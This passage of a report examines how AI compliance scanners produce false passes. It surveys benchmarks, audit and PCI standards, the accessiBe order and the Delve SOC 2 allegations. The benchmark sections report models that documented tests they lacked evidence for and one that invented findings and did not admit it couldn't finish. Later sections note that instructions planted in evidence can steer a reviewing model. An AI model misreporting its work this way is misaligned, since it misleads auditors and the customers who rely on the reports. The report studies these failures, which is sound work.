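Arslan's auditors accepted false accusations, which seems to conflict with Liu and Gao's finding that models check alarms. The difference is probably that Liu and Gao's models had the complete code, while Arslan's had some initial documents and otherwise only what the agents had reported. In one group of cases in Arslan's study where the agents had all been wrong, a smaller model found the true origin 4% of the time from reports and 60% of the time from the raw documentation. A scanner that receives summaries instead of records is less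 able to detect false evidence.

### AIReg-Bench and regulatory documents

The experiments described so far used code and simulated supply chains. *AIReg-Bench* (Marino, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) tested models on documents that companies might write to show compliance with the EU AI Act. Real documents of this kind are mostly confidential, so the researchers had OpenAI's gpt-4.1-mini write 120 excerpts. For each one, the model first described a fictional high-risk system, such as one for credit scoring, then planned whether and how that system would breach a particular article of the Act, and finally wrote technical documentation that a company might give an assessor.

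Three legal experts from a team of six read each excerpt and scored the probability of compliance from 1 to 5. Their agreement, which Marino and colleagues call moderate, was 0.651 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. One credit-scoring excerpt received scores of 1, 5 and 5, so the correct score for some excerpts is a matter of opinion.

Ten models then scored the same excerpts. Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed most closely with the experts' median score, at 0.863 on weighted Cohen's kappa, which also corrects for chance agreement. It was within one point of the experts on all but 7 of the 120 excerpts. OpenAI's o3 mini had the lowest agreement, at 0.624. It scored 54.2% of excerpts above the experts' median and 1.7% below.

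GPT-4o was lenient too, by nearly half a point on average. Asking it to be "harsh" and "critical" reduced the leniency but made its scores less accurate on every other measure. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were slightly stricter than the experts. Marino and colleagues describe the benchmark as a snapshot of September 2025, and every model in it now has a successor.

The experts and the models read the same document, so high agreement between them can't show that the system behaves as described, and newer models won't remove this limitation. In this test, the model that generated the text had instructions to include the breaches, but a developer with something to hide would leave them out. Marino and colleagues warn that developers could "game" AI assessors by manipulating their documentation, but didn't measure how well that would work.

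A later test suggests that buying a specialist tool can't be relied on to avoid these problems. Virgolin, Haszprunar and Regenold (2026), in *Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?*, put 110 questions about the AI Act to three general assistants and five specialist ones, and concluded that specialist development alone did not guarantee better results. They tested knowledge of the law, not the ability to assess a company's evidence.

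### Policies and audit files

Negi, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *ReCon*, ran the test closest to a compliance scanner's work. They collected three sets of real security policies, each with a certified auditor's verdicts on the 93 controls of ISO 27002, the guidance that accompanies ISO 27001. Across the three sets, the auditors had found 169 of the 279 controls covered and 110 not covered. Eight small open models then judged the same policies.

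The best model, Granite 4.1 with 8 billion parameters, reached a balanced accuracy of 75%. This measure averages the share of covered controls that the model passed and the share of uncovered controls that it failed, so a model that passed every control would score 50%. Four of the eight models scored below 60%. The published scores and the auditors' totals imply that Granite's miss rate was between 40% and 50%, although it agreed with the auditors on about 80% of verdicts.

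Negi and colleagues also found that models can produce false passes without any misleading evidence. Their prompt contained both the wording of the ISO requirement and extracts from the policy, and many models confused the two. Gemma 3n reported that a policy mentioned data masking (hiding sensitive values from people who don't need them) when only the requirement did. The confidence scores didn't help to identify such errors, as one model reported a score of 65 both when it was right and when it was wrong.

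The test used models chosen to run on an ordinary computer without a graphics card, so stronger models should do better. It also measured only whether the policies covered the controls, not whether anyone followed the policies.

Stronger models still make related mistakes when they handle audit files. Huang and colleagues built records for six fictional companies, with an average of 179 files each, and had professional auditors examine the models' completed workpapers. Some models confirmed customer payments using a report the client had prepared, although a bank statement was available. Others lacked the records a test required and documented the test with whatever they had, instead of reporting that they couldn't do it. A scanner that does this can report a false pass when evidence is missing.

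The results also varied from run to run. Claude Opus 5.5 met all the criteria in 69% of single attempts, but it met them in all eight attempts on only 44% of the tasks. One good result on a test case therefore doesn't reliably predict the next run on the same evidence. Huang and colleagues scored whole workpapers and didn't plant false evidence, so their figures can't be converted into a false-pass share.

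Two other tests did use misleading material. *AuditFraudBench* (2026) uses real enforcement cases in which companies' disclosures looked compliant but misled investors. It reports that GPT, DeepSeek and Qwen models had limited ability to detect them. *Representation Signatures and Risk-Feedback Alignment in LLM Trading Agents* (2026) includes a small set of tasks in which models audit the records of automated traders. Leading models often found mechanical evidence, such as a changed risk limit, but were unreliable when the wording encouraged them to accept an exaggerated claim. This result is suggestive at most, because there were only eight adversarial tasks.

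A model can also fail by inventing problems. In *When Auditors Fabricate* (2026), researchers planted absurd statements in academic documents and asked a model to find them. When it had too many documents to process, it made up plausible absurdities instead of saying it couldn't finish. Invented findings would produce false fails, which someone would probably investigate, but the experiment still shows that a complete-looking report is poor evidence that the model read everything.

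### Altered images

Evidence about altered screenshots is less direct. *TextShield-R1* (2026) reports that general models that read both text and images are poor at detecting the fine traces left by editing and at locating the altered words. A model trained for the task did better on the study's benchmark of more than 45,000 real and tampered images. *Team MSU GenText-Forensics Challenge 2026 Technical Report* (2026) describes how a single altered digit can leave little visible trace and lead an automated document processing system to act on false information.

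In this research, a model is asked whether an image is a forgery, whereas a compliance scanner checks whether a control passes and may never test for forgery. A general scanner can reasonably be expected to catch fewer altered screenshots than a specialised detector, but these results don't include a detection rate for either on compliance evidence.

### From these tests to an access review

Some of the findings apply with little adjustment to the access review with three marked accounts and two removals. Negi and colleagues used real security policies and real auditors' verdicts, so a scanner that puts the requirement and the evidence in the same prompt runs the risk they observed, though the risk may be smaller with a stronger model. Huang and colleagues saw the same reliance on client-prepared documents in a related kind of audit.

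It is a plausible inference that Liu and Gao's asymmetry also applies to the covering memo, because nothing in their explanation depends on code. A memo stating that IT removed every account gives a model a reason not to count the tickets. However, Thornton's result is a reason for caution, since a model may treat a memo more like a programmer's comment than like a tool's output.

The size of the effect is much less certain. In the example of 1,200 controls, the scanner catches 108 of the 162 failures. If false assurances accompanied all 162 and detection fell by 19 points, about 31 more failures would pass. False passes would then rise from 5% of all passes to 7.7% (85 of 1,111). This estimate is too high because most failed controls wouldn't come with a false assurance. But Liu and Gao's false notes could all be refuted from the code, and they expect that assurances that are harder to refute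 could mislead models more.

The same condition limits their remedy, a separate call that compares the memo with the tickets. That call should detect the missing removal, but it would confirm the memo if the folder also held a fabricated third ticket.

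## What assurance standards require when AI reads the evidence

US auditors have no separate standard for AI, so an auditor who wants to use a scanner's passing result on the access review has to apply general rules about evidence, most of which are older than language models. The payment card industry does have guidelines for using AI in its own assessments.

A scanner run by the auditor is one of the auditor's tools, and the auditor is responsible for its mistakes. If the audited company runs the scanner, the auditor has to check a passing result like any other document the client provides.

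### Sufficient and appropriate evidence

The PCAOB's *AS 1105* is the evidence standard for audits of US public companies. SOC 2 auditors follow different standards, but the main ideas are the same. The auditor must obtain evidence that is sufficient, meaning there is enough of it, and appropriate, meaning relevant and reliable. The amount needed depends on the control's risk and the quality of the evidence. But more evidence of the same type "cannot compensate for the poor quality of that evidence". If a control passed on the basis of one bad screenshot, ten more screenshots from the control's owner would not justify the pass.

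Relevance is the relationship between the evidence and the control's objective. It depends partly on timing and level of detail. A screenshot from July, for example, has little relevance to who could log in during April.

Reliability depends on where the evidence came from and how it reached the auditor. In general, evidence from a knowledgeable outsider is more reliable than evidence from inside the company, evidence the auditor obtains directly is more reliable than evidence passed on by someone else, and an original is more reliable than a copy. An uploaded screenshot is a copy that comes from inside the company and reaches the auditor indirectly. A query that the auditor's own scanner sends to the login system is more direct and closer to the original, although the system still belongs to the company. In the example of 1,200 controls, this ranking alone would have led an auditor to the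 120 passes based on screenshots, a third of which were false.

AS 1105 also counts information that contradicts the company's claims as evidence. When two sources disagree, the auditor must do the work needed to resolve the conflict. In the access review, a pass that cites the covering memo and ignores the missing third ticket leaves such a conflict unresolved. The memo would not be enough even without the conflict, because answers from the company's staff alone are never enough to conclude that a control is effective.

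The rule on forgery is weaker. The PCAOB does not expect auditors to be experts in authenticating documents, and it requires them to change or add procedures only if "conditions indicate that a document may not be authentic". This makes sense when an experienced person handles each ticket and may notice an odd one. But when a scanner reads the tickets, the only reader may be a model that nobody asked to look for forgeries. The auditor would then never learn of the conditions that require extra work.

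### Files that come from the company

When an auditor uses information that the company produced, AS 1105 requires the auditor to test its accuracy and completeness, or to test the controls over them. The row count that exposes a filtered export is a completeness test. The auditor must also judge whether the information is precise and detailed enough for the audit.

The same paragraph probably covers the scanner's verdicts when the company runs the scanner, because a pass on the company's dashboard is also information the company produced. This is an interpretation, since the standard doesn't mention scanners. If it is right, an auditor who wants to rely on the 1,080 passes has to test either their accuracy or the controls meant to ensure it. In practice, testing their accuracy means comparing at least a sample of the passes with the underlying records.

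A newer paragraph, .10A, covers electronic information that the company received from an outside source and gave to the auditor, such as a payroll provider's list of employees who have left. The auditor must find out where the information came from and how the company received, stored and processed it. The auditor must then either test whether the company modified it or test the company's controls over it.

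Paragraph .10A is part of the PCAOB's amendments on technology-assisted analysis, which the Federal Register (2024) describes as analysing information in electronic form with technology-based tools. The amendments apply to audits of fiscal years beginning on or after 15 December 2025, so the first year covered for calendar-year companies is 2026.

Audit firms found the paragraph hard to interpret. The Center for Audit Quality (2025), which represents firms that audit public companies, told the PCAOB in July 2025 that some of its members were worried about whether they could comply. In a policy statement, the PCAOB (2025) explained that the paragraph "does not prescribe the nature, timing, or extent of procedures". Its staff also published examples in October 2025. An auditor must therefore check for modification but has considerable freedom in how to do so.

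The amendments also changed *AS 2301*, the standard on how auditors respond to risk. An auditor who uses such a tool to test individual transactions must investigate the items it flags, according to a 2026 survey of the rules by Svetlana Gadzhieva for CalCPA, the California accountants' society. This duty doesn't cover false passes, because the tool didn't flag them. The general duty to have sufficient evidence still applies to items the tool didn't flag, but it gives the auditor much less direction.

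CalCPA adds that the amendments do not specifically address AI. Audit firms assume existing standards permit them to use AI, but the PCAOB has not formally confirmed this.

Inspectors have already found that some firms used AI to pick out unusual accounting entries without documenting how they had calibrated the tool, what data it used or how they had dealt with its false alarms. CalCPA explains that this is a deficiency even if the tool's output was right. A PCAOB board member has warned that inspectors could instead demand so much documentation of a model that AI-assisted work becomes costlier to defend than manual sampling. That worry is reasonable, but a reviewer can't judge a pass without knowing at least which evidence the model read and what it had to decide.

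### SOC 2 examinations

A SOC 2 auditor works under the AICPA's attestation standards, which cover reports on matters other than financial statements. According to *Proposed attestation changes* in the Journal of Accountancy, AT-C 105 applies to every attestation engagement, and AT-C 205 adds requirements for an examination, which ends in an opinion like the one in a SOC 2 report. The current AT-C 205 applies to reports dated on or after 15 June 2022, according to Tysiac in the same journal.

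In an examination, the auditor has to obtain reasonable assurance, a high but not absolute level of confidence, that the subject matter is free from material misstatement. Journal of Accountancy's *Proposed revisions to examination and review engagements in the attestation standards*, by members of the AICPA's standards staff, equates this with the assurance that a financial statement audit requires. A SOC 2 auditor therefore can't justify accepting weaker evidence just because the report is about security.

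The attestation standards have been less specific about how to reach that level. O'Reilly's *AT-C 205 Assertion-Based Examination Engagements*, a practitioners' guide, includes sampling and the reliability of the organisation's information among its topics, so the current standards do address both. But the National Association of State Boards of Accountancy (NASBA), whose members regulate US accountants, observes in its *Response Template for Exposure Draft of Proposed SSAE* (2026) that practitioners have often turned to the auditing standards where the attestation standards gave less detailed direction.

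AU-C 500, the AICPA's evidence standard for audits of private companies, lets auditors use AI tools, but they must still evaluate what the tools produce. When the AICPA revised the standard, its chief auditor, Bob Dohrer, told CPA Practice Advisor that the new text "recognizes the use of automated tools and techniques", including AI, to obtain audit evidence. CalCPA applies the private-company rules to auditors' use of AI and concludes that a "green-lit dashboard" isn't sufficient appropriate evidence on its own. The auditor's records must also allow an experienced auditor with no connection to the engagement to understand what the AI did and why the auditor accepted the result, so a note that "an AI tool was used" isn't enough.

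In February 2026, the AICPA's standards board proposed bringing AT-C 205 closer to AU-C 500. According to the Journal of Accountancy, the draft would require a SOC 2 auditor to decide whether information is precise and detailed enough and to obtain evidence that it is accurate and complete, much as AS 1105 already requires in public-company audits. The draft also strengthens the requirements on suspected fraud and moves the documentation rules into AT-C 105, so they cover every kind of engagement. NASBA supported both the closer alignment and the move.

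The draft treats the resources an auditor uses to do the work separately from the sources of information the auditor uses as evidence. An auditor's own scanner seems to be a resource, while a client's dashboard seems to be a source of information. The same software could therefore fall under different requirements depending on who runs it.

The proposed changes would apply to engagements beginning on or after 15 June 2029, so SOC 2 auditors will use the current text for at least two more years. Until then, the AICPA is relying on reminders. Its ethics staff have warned about contracts that let a tool provider restrict the auditor's access to evidence. Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* quotes an AICPA vice president complaining that some firms lean "too heavily" on outside platforms.

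### The payment card industry's guidelines

The most specific text is the PCI Security Standards Council's *Integrating Artificial Intelligence in PCI Assessments* (2025). The council publishes the PCI standards and qualifies the assessors who check compliance with them. It released version 1.0 of the guidelines in March 2025 and does not appear to have replaced it. The council's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) mentions a second AI document, but that one gives principles for building and running AI systems in payment environments, not for assessing them.

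Under the guidelines, AI is a tool and cannot be an assessor. A model may review documents, logs and settings and point out possible problems. It should not make the final decision on whether the business complies, overall or with any individual requirement. Nor should it interpret complex requirements, carry out on-site inspections or authorise the release of a report. A scanner's pass is therefore at most a suggestion to the human assessor. The lead assessor and the assessor's company are responsible for the result, including any errors introduced by the AI.

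The PCI Security Standards Council expects assessor companies to check both the tool and its output. Before they use a tool, they should test it against known benchmarks and run a pilot. They should use it only on the types of evidence they have tested and approved it for, so a tool that performed well on log files would need a separate test before it read screenshots. The person who validates the tool's accuracy should be qualified and should not have helped develop it, though they may work for the same company. The tool should keep a record that lets a reviewer trace the output back to the evidence.

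Once the tool is in use, a qualified person reviews and approves its outputs. Assessor companies should also compare AI results with manual assessments and check any AI-written text in the final report against the raw assessment data. These checks could catch misread dates and tables, but they would rarely expose a filtered export because they use the same file.

The third element is disclosure to the client. Before using AI on the client's data, the assessor should obtain consent and explain which tasks the AI will perform, which models it uses and how people will check the outputs. The guidelines do not ask the assessor to give this information to the banks or business partners who later rely on the report, although those readers have more to lose from a false pass than the client does.

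The guidelines are stricter when a company uses its own AI to monitor its compliance. Assessors "cannot rely on the AI's assessment of evidence" and must do their own sampling, examinations and interviews under the normal PCI testing requirements. This is the clearest rule in any of these texts, but it concerns samples of the underlying systems and records, so an assessor could comply without measuring how often the company's scanner was wrong.

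The guidelines also set no maximum error rate and do not specify what a benchmark should contain or how many results to compare with manual work. They do not define an adequate human review either, so an assessor who approves 1,080 passes in an afternoon could claim to have reviewed them all.

The UK FRC's 2026 guidance on generative and agentic AI addresses some of the same issues in its warnings about deficient output and misuse of output.

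| | AICPA attestation standards | PCAOB AS 1105 | PCI guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is responsible? | The accountant who signs the report | The auditor | The lead assessor and the assessor's company |
| What must they validate? | The reliability of the organisation's information, with more detail in the 2026 proposal | The accuracy and completeness of company information, and whether the company changed outside information | The tool before use, and its outputs afterwards |
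| What must they document? | The work behind the opinion, under general rules | A separate standard governs this; inspectors have criticised missing records of calibration, data and false alarms | How the firm selects, configures, tests and oversees the tool, and which evidence it may read |
| Must they sample AI verdicts? | Implied only | Implied only | For the company's own AI, they must sample the underlying evidence. For the assessor's AI, people review the outputs and compare results with manual work |

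### Whether testing every item makes sampling obsolete

Sellers of automated testing can object that auditors sampled 25 accounts because they had no time to look at all 500, while a scanner can look at every one. On this view, sampling the scanner's results would bring back a limitation that the software has removed.

The objection has support in the standards. AS 1105 permits auditors to test every item, and one situation it lists as suitable is when they can automate a procedure effectively and apply it to the whole population. The AICPA took a similar position in October 2025 in a set of questions and answers, which are nonbinding guidance. Ho reports in *AICPA Issues Technical Q&As on Technology Use in Financial Statement Audits* that analysing entire populations can reduce or eliminate sampling risk, the risk that the sample is unlike the whole. The gain can be large. If one of 500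 accounts is wrong, an auditor who picks 25 at random has a 95% chance of missing it.

But sampling risk is only one way to reach a wrong conclusion. An auditor can also select the right item and misjudge it, which auditors call nonsampling risk, and looking at more items does nothing to reduce that. In the example of 1,200 controls, the scanner tested everything and still produced 54 false passes. Its reported failure rate depends on three quantities:

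Reported failure rate = F × (1 − M) + (1 − F) × A

F is the share of controls that truly failed, which is 162 of 1,200, or 13.5%. M is the miss rate, one third. A is the share of working controls that the scanner wrongly failed, which is 12 of 1,038, or about 1.2%. The first term comes to 9% and the second to 1%, so the scanner reports a failure rate of 10% instead of the true 13.5%. The formula does not include the number of controls tested, so a scan of 12,000 similar controls with the same error rates would also understate the failure rate by 3.5 percentage points.

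A sample of the scanner's passes is therefore used to estimate how often the scanner is wrong, whereas the old sample of accounts stood in for those nobody had time to examine. Nobody can estimate this error rate from the scanner's verdicts alone, however many there are, so someone has to compare a number of passes with better evidence than the scanner used.

The objection is strongest where a fixed rule compares reliable records. In the AICPA's example, as Ho describes it, a tool matches payments from automated bank feeds to invoices and shipping records, and the auditor investigates every unmatched item. The bank feed comes from outside the company, and checking whether two amounts match rarely requires interpretation. An uploaded review sheet, by contrast, comes from the company itself, and a language model has to interpret it. Even for the data tools it describes, the AICPA says that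 using them "may not necessarily eliminate the need for audit sampling".

"Every item" also means only every item in the systems that the company connected to the tool.

A company might re-check only the passes that look risky, such as the 120 based on screenshots. This is a sensible way to find errors, but under AS 1105, an auditor who selects items because of a particular characteristic can't project the results to the entire population. If the company found 40 false passes among those 120, it still wouldn't know how many there are among the other 960.

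### Evidence written to steer the model

Neither AS 1105 nor the PCI guidelines address text placed in a document to influence the AI that reads it. The nearest provision in AS 1105, on authenticity, covers forged documents and changes to a document's terms that nobody disclosed to the auditor. It fits this problem badly because a supplier's report with a hidden instruction to the model may be exactly the document the supplier sent. Paragraph .10A has a similar limit, since the auditor tests whether the company modified the information after receiving it.

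The PCI Security Standards Council warns that AI may misunderstand findings, produce incorrect content or show bias, but not that a client or supplier may deliberately cause these failures. An assessor company could complete the recommended validation using only honest documents and learn nothing about how the tool behaves when a document contains instructions for the tool. The AI precautions listed in CalCPA's survey cover vendor security, data quality and excessive trust in automated results, but not deliberate manipulation of the model.

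The general duties still apply. Evidence that has manipulated the model is not a reliable basis for an opinion, and an auditor who suspects manipulation must resolve that doubt before relying on the verdict. But the second duty applies only once someone suspects manipulation, and none of these texts calls for auditors to look for instructions in the evidence, test the scanner with documents that contain them, or keep everything the model received so that someone else can review it later.

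### What a tool's seller may claim

The standards place responsibility on the auditor or assessor, but sellers of compliance software also have legal obligations about what they promise. In January 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) announced a complaint against accessiBe, which had claimed that its AI-powered plug-in could make any website comply with the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines, a widely used technical standard for making websites accessible to people with disabilities. The FTC alleged that the plug-in did not make every user's site comply. It also alleged that accessiBe had presented reviews by people it had paid or had ties to as independent opinions.

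In April 2025, the FTC voted 3 to 0 to approve a final order requiring accessiBe to pay $1 million. The order bars the company from claiming that its automated products can make any website compliant, or keep one compliant over time, unless it has evidence to support the claim. It also bars the company from presenting reviewers as independent when they are not.

The FTC's case against accessiBe is a limited precedent for compliance scanners. It ended in a settlement, so no court decided whether the allegations were true, and the order binds only accessiBe. Because the case concerns advertising, a customer who lost data after trusting a false pass would get nothing from it, and an auditor who relied on that pass would still be responsible for the audit opinion. The case does show that the FTC will treat "our software makes you compliant" as a factual claim that the seller must be able to support.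 A buyer can ask for the same support before signing a contract. The most useful support would be the scanner's false-pass share on the kinds of evidence the buyer will upload, along with who measured it and how.

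## Why the checker must be independent: the Delve case

When a tool provider states how often its passes are wrong, it may have measured that rate itself. Even an outside auditor may depend on the provider for clients and evidence. Delve, a US start-up that sold compliance software, faces detailed public accusations about such an arrangement. Its accusers say customers received SOC 2 reports full of passes that no auditor had tested. Delve denies this.

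### From the leak to the offer of re-audits

Karun Kaushik and Selin Kocalar dropped out of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in 2023 to build Delve. The company reached a valuation of $300 million and joined the start-up accelerator Y Combinator, according to *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* in The Tech, MIT's student newspaper. Delve offered help with SOC 2, ISO 27001, the US rules on health records (HIPAA) and the EU's data protection law (GDPR). *The Delve Scandal*, published by Captain Compliance, a vendor of privacy services, describes the pitch as AI-powered certification in days instead of months.

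In late December 2025, several hundred Delve customers received an anonymous email. It claimed that a company spreadsheet linking to their confidential audit reports was open to the public, and that Delve, rather than the auditors, was writing the reports. Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal* reports that Kaushik, the chief executive, confirmed the leak a few days later but assured customers that their reports were valid. In his email, which DeepDelver (2026) reproduces in *Delve*, Kaushik blamed "human error" for the exposure, described the linked files as draft audit reports, and said that no outsider had got into Delve's platform or its sensitive databases.

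DeepDelver is the pseudonym of someone at a former Delve customer who worked with people at other customers and published their findings in March 2026. They accuse Delve of writing the auditors' conclusions, supplying made-up evidence and sending customers to audit firms that signed without checking. DeepDelver has first-hand knowledge but also took part, admitting that their own company adopted Delve's ready-made minutes for a board meeting that never took place.

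Delve denied the accusations on 20 March. Its *Response to Misleading Claims* stated that independent, licensed auditors test the controls and issue every final report. Delve then offered customers a free re-audit and a free penetration test, but still denied faking evidence.

Y Combinator removed Delve from its directory, but the reason has not been established. The Tech reports that Kocalar described the removal as "parting ways", while Captain Compliance repeats an unconfirmed report that Y Combinator asked the company to leave.

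In early April, Kaushik gave a new account of the leak in *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks*. He said that an attacker had bought Delve's product under false pretences, taken internal data and used it for a smear campaign. This is partly compatible with his December email, since someone could have copied a spreadsheet that Delve had exposed by mistake. But in December he had said the problem was limited to one document, and in April he described numerous attempts to access the company's information.

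How the files leaked has no bearing on who wrote the conclusions in them. Kaushik accused DeepDelver of fabricating claims and taking data out of context, but he did not call the leaked reports forgeries. He wrote that Delve "fell short of the standard we hold ourselves to", and that it was removing audit firms that did not meet its standards and halting any automation that touched audit workflows. He therefore admitted to problems with the audit arrangements, but not to fake reports.

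Corporate Compliance Insights stresses that the allegations remain unproven, and The Tech's article mentions no charge or ruling against Delve. But IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) warns that the companies that relied on the reports may bear the liability if the certifications are flawed.

### The same conclusions in 259 reports

DeepDelver analysed the text of 575 leaked files: 81 ISO 27001 forms and 494 SOC 2 reports, including 259 Type II reports. The same sentence about security software that scans devices automatically appeared in 493 of the 494 SOC 2 reports.

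That figure is the weaker part of the analysis, although it attracts attention. The sentence comes from the section where a company describes its own systems, and small software companies with the same tool provider might well start from the same description. But the description may be false. DeepDelver says their own company never installed such software.

The test results in the Type II reports matter more, because only the auditor may write them. All 259 reports had the same four conclusions, each stating that the auditor could not test whether a control had operated:

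| Control | Reason given for not testing it |
|---|---|
| Documenting security incidents and learning from them | No security incidents |
| Telling staff about significant changes in key roles | No significant changes |
| Keeping cybersecurity insurance | No cyber incidents |
| Deleting a customer's data when the customer leaves | No customer left |

Any of these four conclusions could be true of one company. For example, if no customer leaves, an auditor can't test how the company deletes departing customers' data, and usually says so. But it is much harder to believe that the same conclusion is true of all 259 companies. Suppose each company had a 95% chance of losing no customers during its audit period, which DeepDelver gives as three months. If the companies were independent of each other, the chance that none lost a customer would be 0.95²⁵⁹, or less than two in a million. At 99%, it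 would be about 7%, and that covers only one of the four conclusions.

This calculation counts each file as a separate company, which slightly favors DeepDelver, because the spreadsheet also contained test entries and multiple reports for the same company. Even with only 200 real companies, the chance at 95% would be below one in 25,000.

The error in the insurance result is clear without a calculation. An auditor can check whether a company has insurance by reading the policy, whether or not an incident has occurred, so the stated reason belongs to some other control. The conclusion about security incidents was also missing the same word in every report ("because there no security incidents"). An auditor who considered each control separately would be unlikely to make both mistakes 259 times, but a template would reproduce them automatically.

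Still, auditors reuse standard phrases, so identical wording could come from a firm that did its tests and then wrote up the results carelessly. DeepDelver needs evidence about timing to show that the conclusions came before the tests.

Some of the leaked drafts contained the test procedures, the results and the auditor's opinion before customers had filled in their company description, network diagram or signature. In one test entry, someone had typed "g" as the company's name, and the resulting file included an independent auditor's report on "g". Nobody can have examined a company that doesn't exist, so the opinion in at least that file was written before any examination.

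An auditor could have taken such a draft, tested everything and corrected it, so DeepDelver compared drafts with final reports. For a company called Ziina, the only difference they found was the auditor's digital signature, and they say the same is true of the other companies in the spreadsheet. If that is right, either nobody did the tests or the tests led to no changes in the text.

DeepDelver also compares the standard results with what their own company did. According to the reports, an auditor inspected evidence of daily backups and found no exceptions, but DeepDelver's company made no daily backups. The reports also describe a board with independent members, while the company's board consisted of its founders. These would be clear false passes, but the only evidence for them here is one anonymous customer's account.

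Delve's "trust pages", where its customers show their security measures to the public, were also uniform. Of 322 pages for companies with only SOC 2, 321 listed the same 51 controls, including that the company conducts access reviews. DeepDelver says their company's page was already complete when they first logged in. So before anyone had opened a list of accounts, a company's prospective customer could have read that it conducts access reviews.

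### Delve's reply about templates

Delve argues that overlap between reports is normal because compliance platforms let customers adopt a fixed set of controls based on AICPA and ISO standards, and auditors supply the report templates. It also says that customers are responsible for editing whatever it gives them, and that templates for policies and minutes are "starting points only".

This is a fair answer to the complaint about shared descriptions and controls, but it doesn't explain the shared results. Two companies that use the same cloud host and must meet the same criteria should have similar reports, and an auditor who tests similar controls may use similar procedures. A template can include a test of how a company deletes departing customers' data, but the finding that no customer left has to come from checking that company's records.

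Delve's own description of the process also leaves the main question open. Delve says it gives auditors access to the evidence and provides a draft report for customers to edit, and that the auditors "next" test the controls and issue the final report. So even in Delve's account, the draft comes before the tests, and Delve doesn't say in its reply whether that draft already contained test results. The auditors' working papers could settle the main question if they included dated records of tests on each company. Final reports in which an auditor had changed a drafted result could also settle it.

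One leaked report did depart from the standard description. Duos Edge, a subsidiary of a listed company, had replaced it with a detailed account of its own systems. According to DeepDelver, the controls, test procedures and conclusions were still the same as in the other reports, even though the new description included many security measures that the standard tests didn't cover. If DeepDelver's comparison is accurate, the auditor used the standard tests without adapting them to Duos Edge's systems.

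### How little AI was involved

The accusation is that no independent party tested the controls, which could happen with any compliance software or with none. The case therefore provides almost no evidence of how easily a false document can deceive an AI model. DeepDelver calls the product "practically devoid of any real AI" and describes it as a set of forms with default answers and places to upload screenshots. They count 14 integrations that collect data automatically, while Delve claims more than 120 and Kaushik refers to more than 600 automated tests. Even if Delve's figures are right, an automated test may be a fixed rule that doesn't use an AI model.

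One of the two AI features in DeepDelver's account was a chat assistant, which told DeepDelver more than half the time that the evidence on the platform was insufficient. Apparently this had no effect on the audit. So a model that detects bad evidence is of little use if the people who sign the report don't have to address the problems it flags.

The other feature answered security questionnaires from prospective customers and filled in about 70% of the questions for DeepDelver's company. It took answers from the company's policies and stated that the company had undergone a 200-hour penetration test, which DeepDelver says never happened. Treating a policy as proof of practice is a common error, but here the false answer went straight to a prospective customer without an auditor reviewing it.

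### The AICPA's guidance on tool providers

The AICPA published a warning about quick, cheap SOC 2 reports in February 2026, before DeepDelver's post. Its ethics guidance followed in April, in the Journal of Accountancy. The guidance covers auditors who have a business arrangement with a tool provider and also examine that provider's customers, though it doesn't mention Delve.

Referrals are the most ordinary source of pressure on an auditor. An auditor may get a large share of its clients from one tool provider, or work with that provider exclusively. The AICPA regards this as a possible threat to independence even if no one pays for the referrals. Without being told, an auditor who fails too many controls might expect fewer introductions the next year.

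Some providers sell the examination as part of a package and set the auditor's fee, or reserve the right to change it. Under the AICPA's rules, the auditor must set the fee using professional judgement. The auditor may consider the time saved by knowing the software, but may not use the provider's other services to justify the price. If a third party effectively controls the fee, the auditor's independence may be impaired. A low fixed fee can also make false passes more likely, because it pays for few of the hours needed to re-test controls.

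Providers may also impose deadlines that leave no room for the auditor's judgement about risk, staffing and evidence, for example because they sold the customer a report "in days". The quarterly access review with a missing third ticket takes longer to resolve than one where everything matches, so a fixed deadline gives the auditor a reason to pass it.

Some contracts require the auditor to pay the tool provider for evidence, so every additional check costs the auditor money. The AICPA questions whether such an auditor can always obtain sufficient evidence. Other clauses forbid the auditor to "disparage" the provider, which could stop the auditor from telling the client that the software got something wrong. The provider may also have a contractual right to observe the audit or sit in on the auditor's discussions with the client.

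The last concern is advertising. Promises of a "clean audit" or a "100% pass rate" may break the profession's rules, and those rules still apply to an auditor who lets the tool provider make the promise. DeepDelver says Delve told them it had never failed an audit. A customer can't learn much from such a record, because it would result from either careful preparation or a lack of testing.

The AICPA doesn't prohibit auditors from working with tool providers. An auditor has to identify threats to independence, judge whether those threats are significant and apply safeguards. If no safeguard is adequate, the auditor should decline the work or end it. This leaves much to the judgement of the auditor, whose income is at stake, which is one reason to have someone else inspect them.

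### Why one file is not enough

US accounting firms undergo peer review, in which outside accountants inspect a selection of each firm's work. In May 2026, the AICPA alerted its reviewers to risks in SOC 2 engagements. One risk, according to the Journal of Accountancy, is that a firm gives different clients identical reports, risk assessments, sample sizes and test procedures.

The alert warns that looking at a single SOC 2 file is often insufficient. The leaked reports show why. A reviewer who opened one of them would have found four controls that the auditor couldn't test, each with a reason, and might have accepted every reason except the odd one about insurance. The reviewer would have seen the pattern only by comparing several reports.

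Reviewers should therefore find out how a firm uses outside platforms, whether its timetables are reasonable and whether it adapts its work to each client. If the risk looks high, they may select several engagements, often about five, from different partners in the firm. They then compare the reports with each other and with the previous year's, focusing on the parts that need judgement about a particular client.

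Work that fails this review in important respects is "nonconforming", meaning the auditor didn't follow professional standards. The firm may then receive a deficiency in its peer-review report and have to change its quality system or pay for outside reviews of completed engagements. AICPA staff planned to start contacting reviewers of SOC 2 firms on 1 June, early enough to influence which files the reviewers selected. In some cases, a specialist re-examines an engagement to check the peer reviewer's conclusion.

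Peer review examines the accounting firm, so it may reveal that an auditor copied passes from a platform, but it doesn't measure how many of the platform's passes were wrong. Even careful reports that differ from one another could all rely on the same scanner's errors.

### Four questions about independence

The Delve dispute and the AICPA's guidance suggest four questions to ask about anyone who checks a scanner.

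The audited company pays for an ordinary SOC 2 examination, so payment by an interested party can't by itself disqualify a checker. It matters more whether the checker's fee or next job depends on the result. A checker who gets most of their work from the scanner's seller has a reason to find few false passes. It would be better if the audit committee, which oversees audits on the board's behalf, or a large customer paid the checker.

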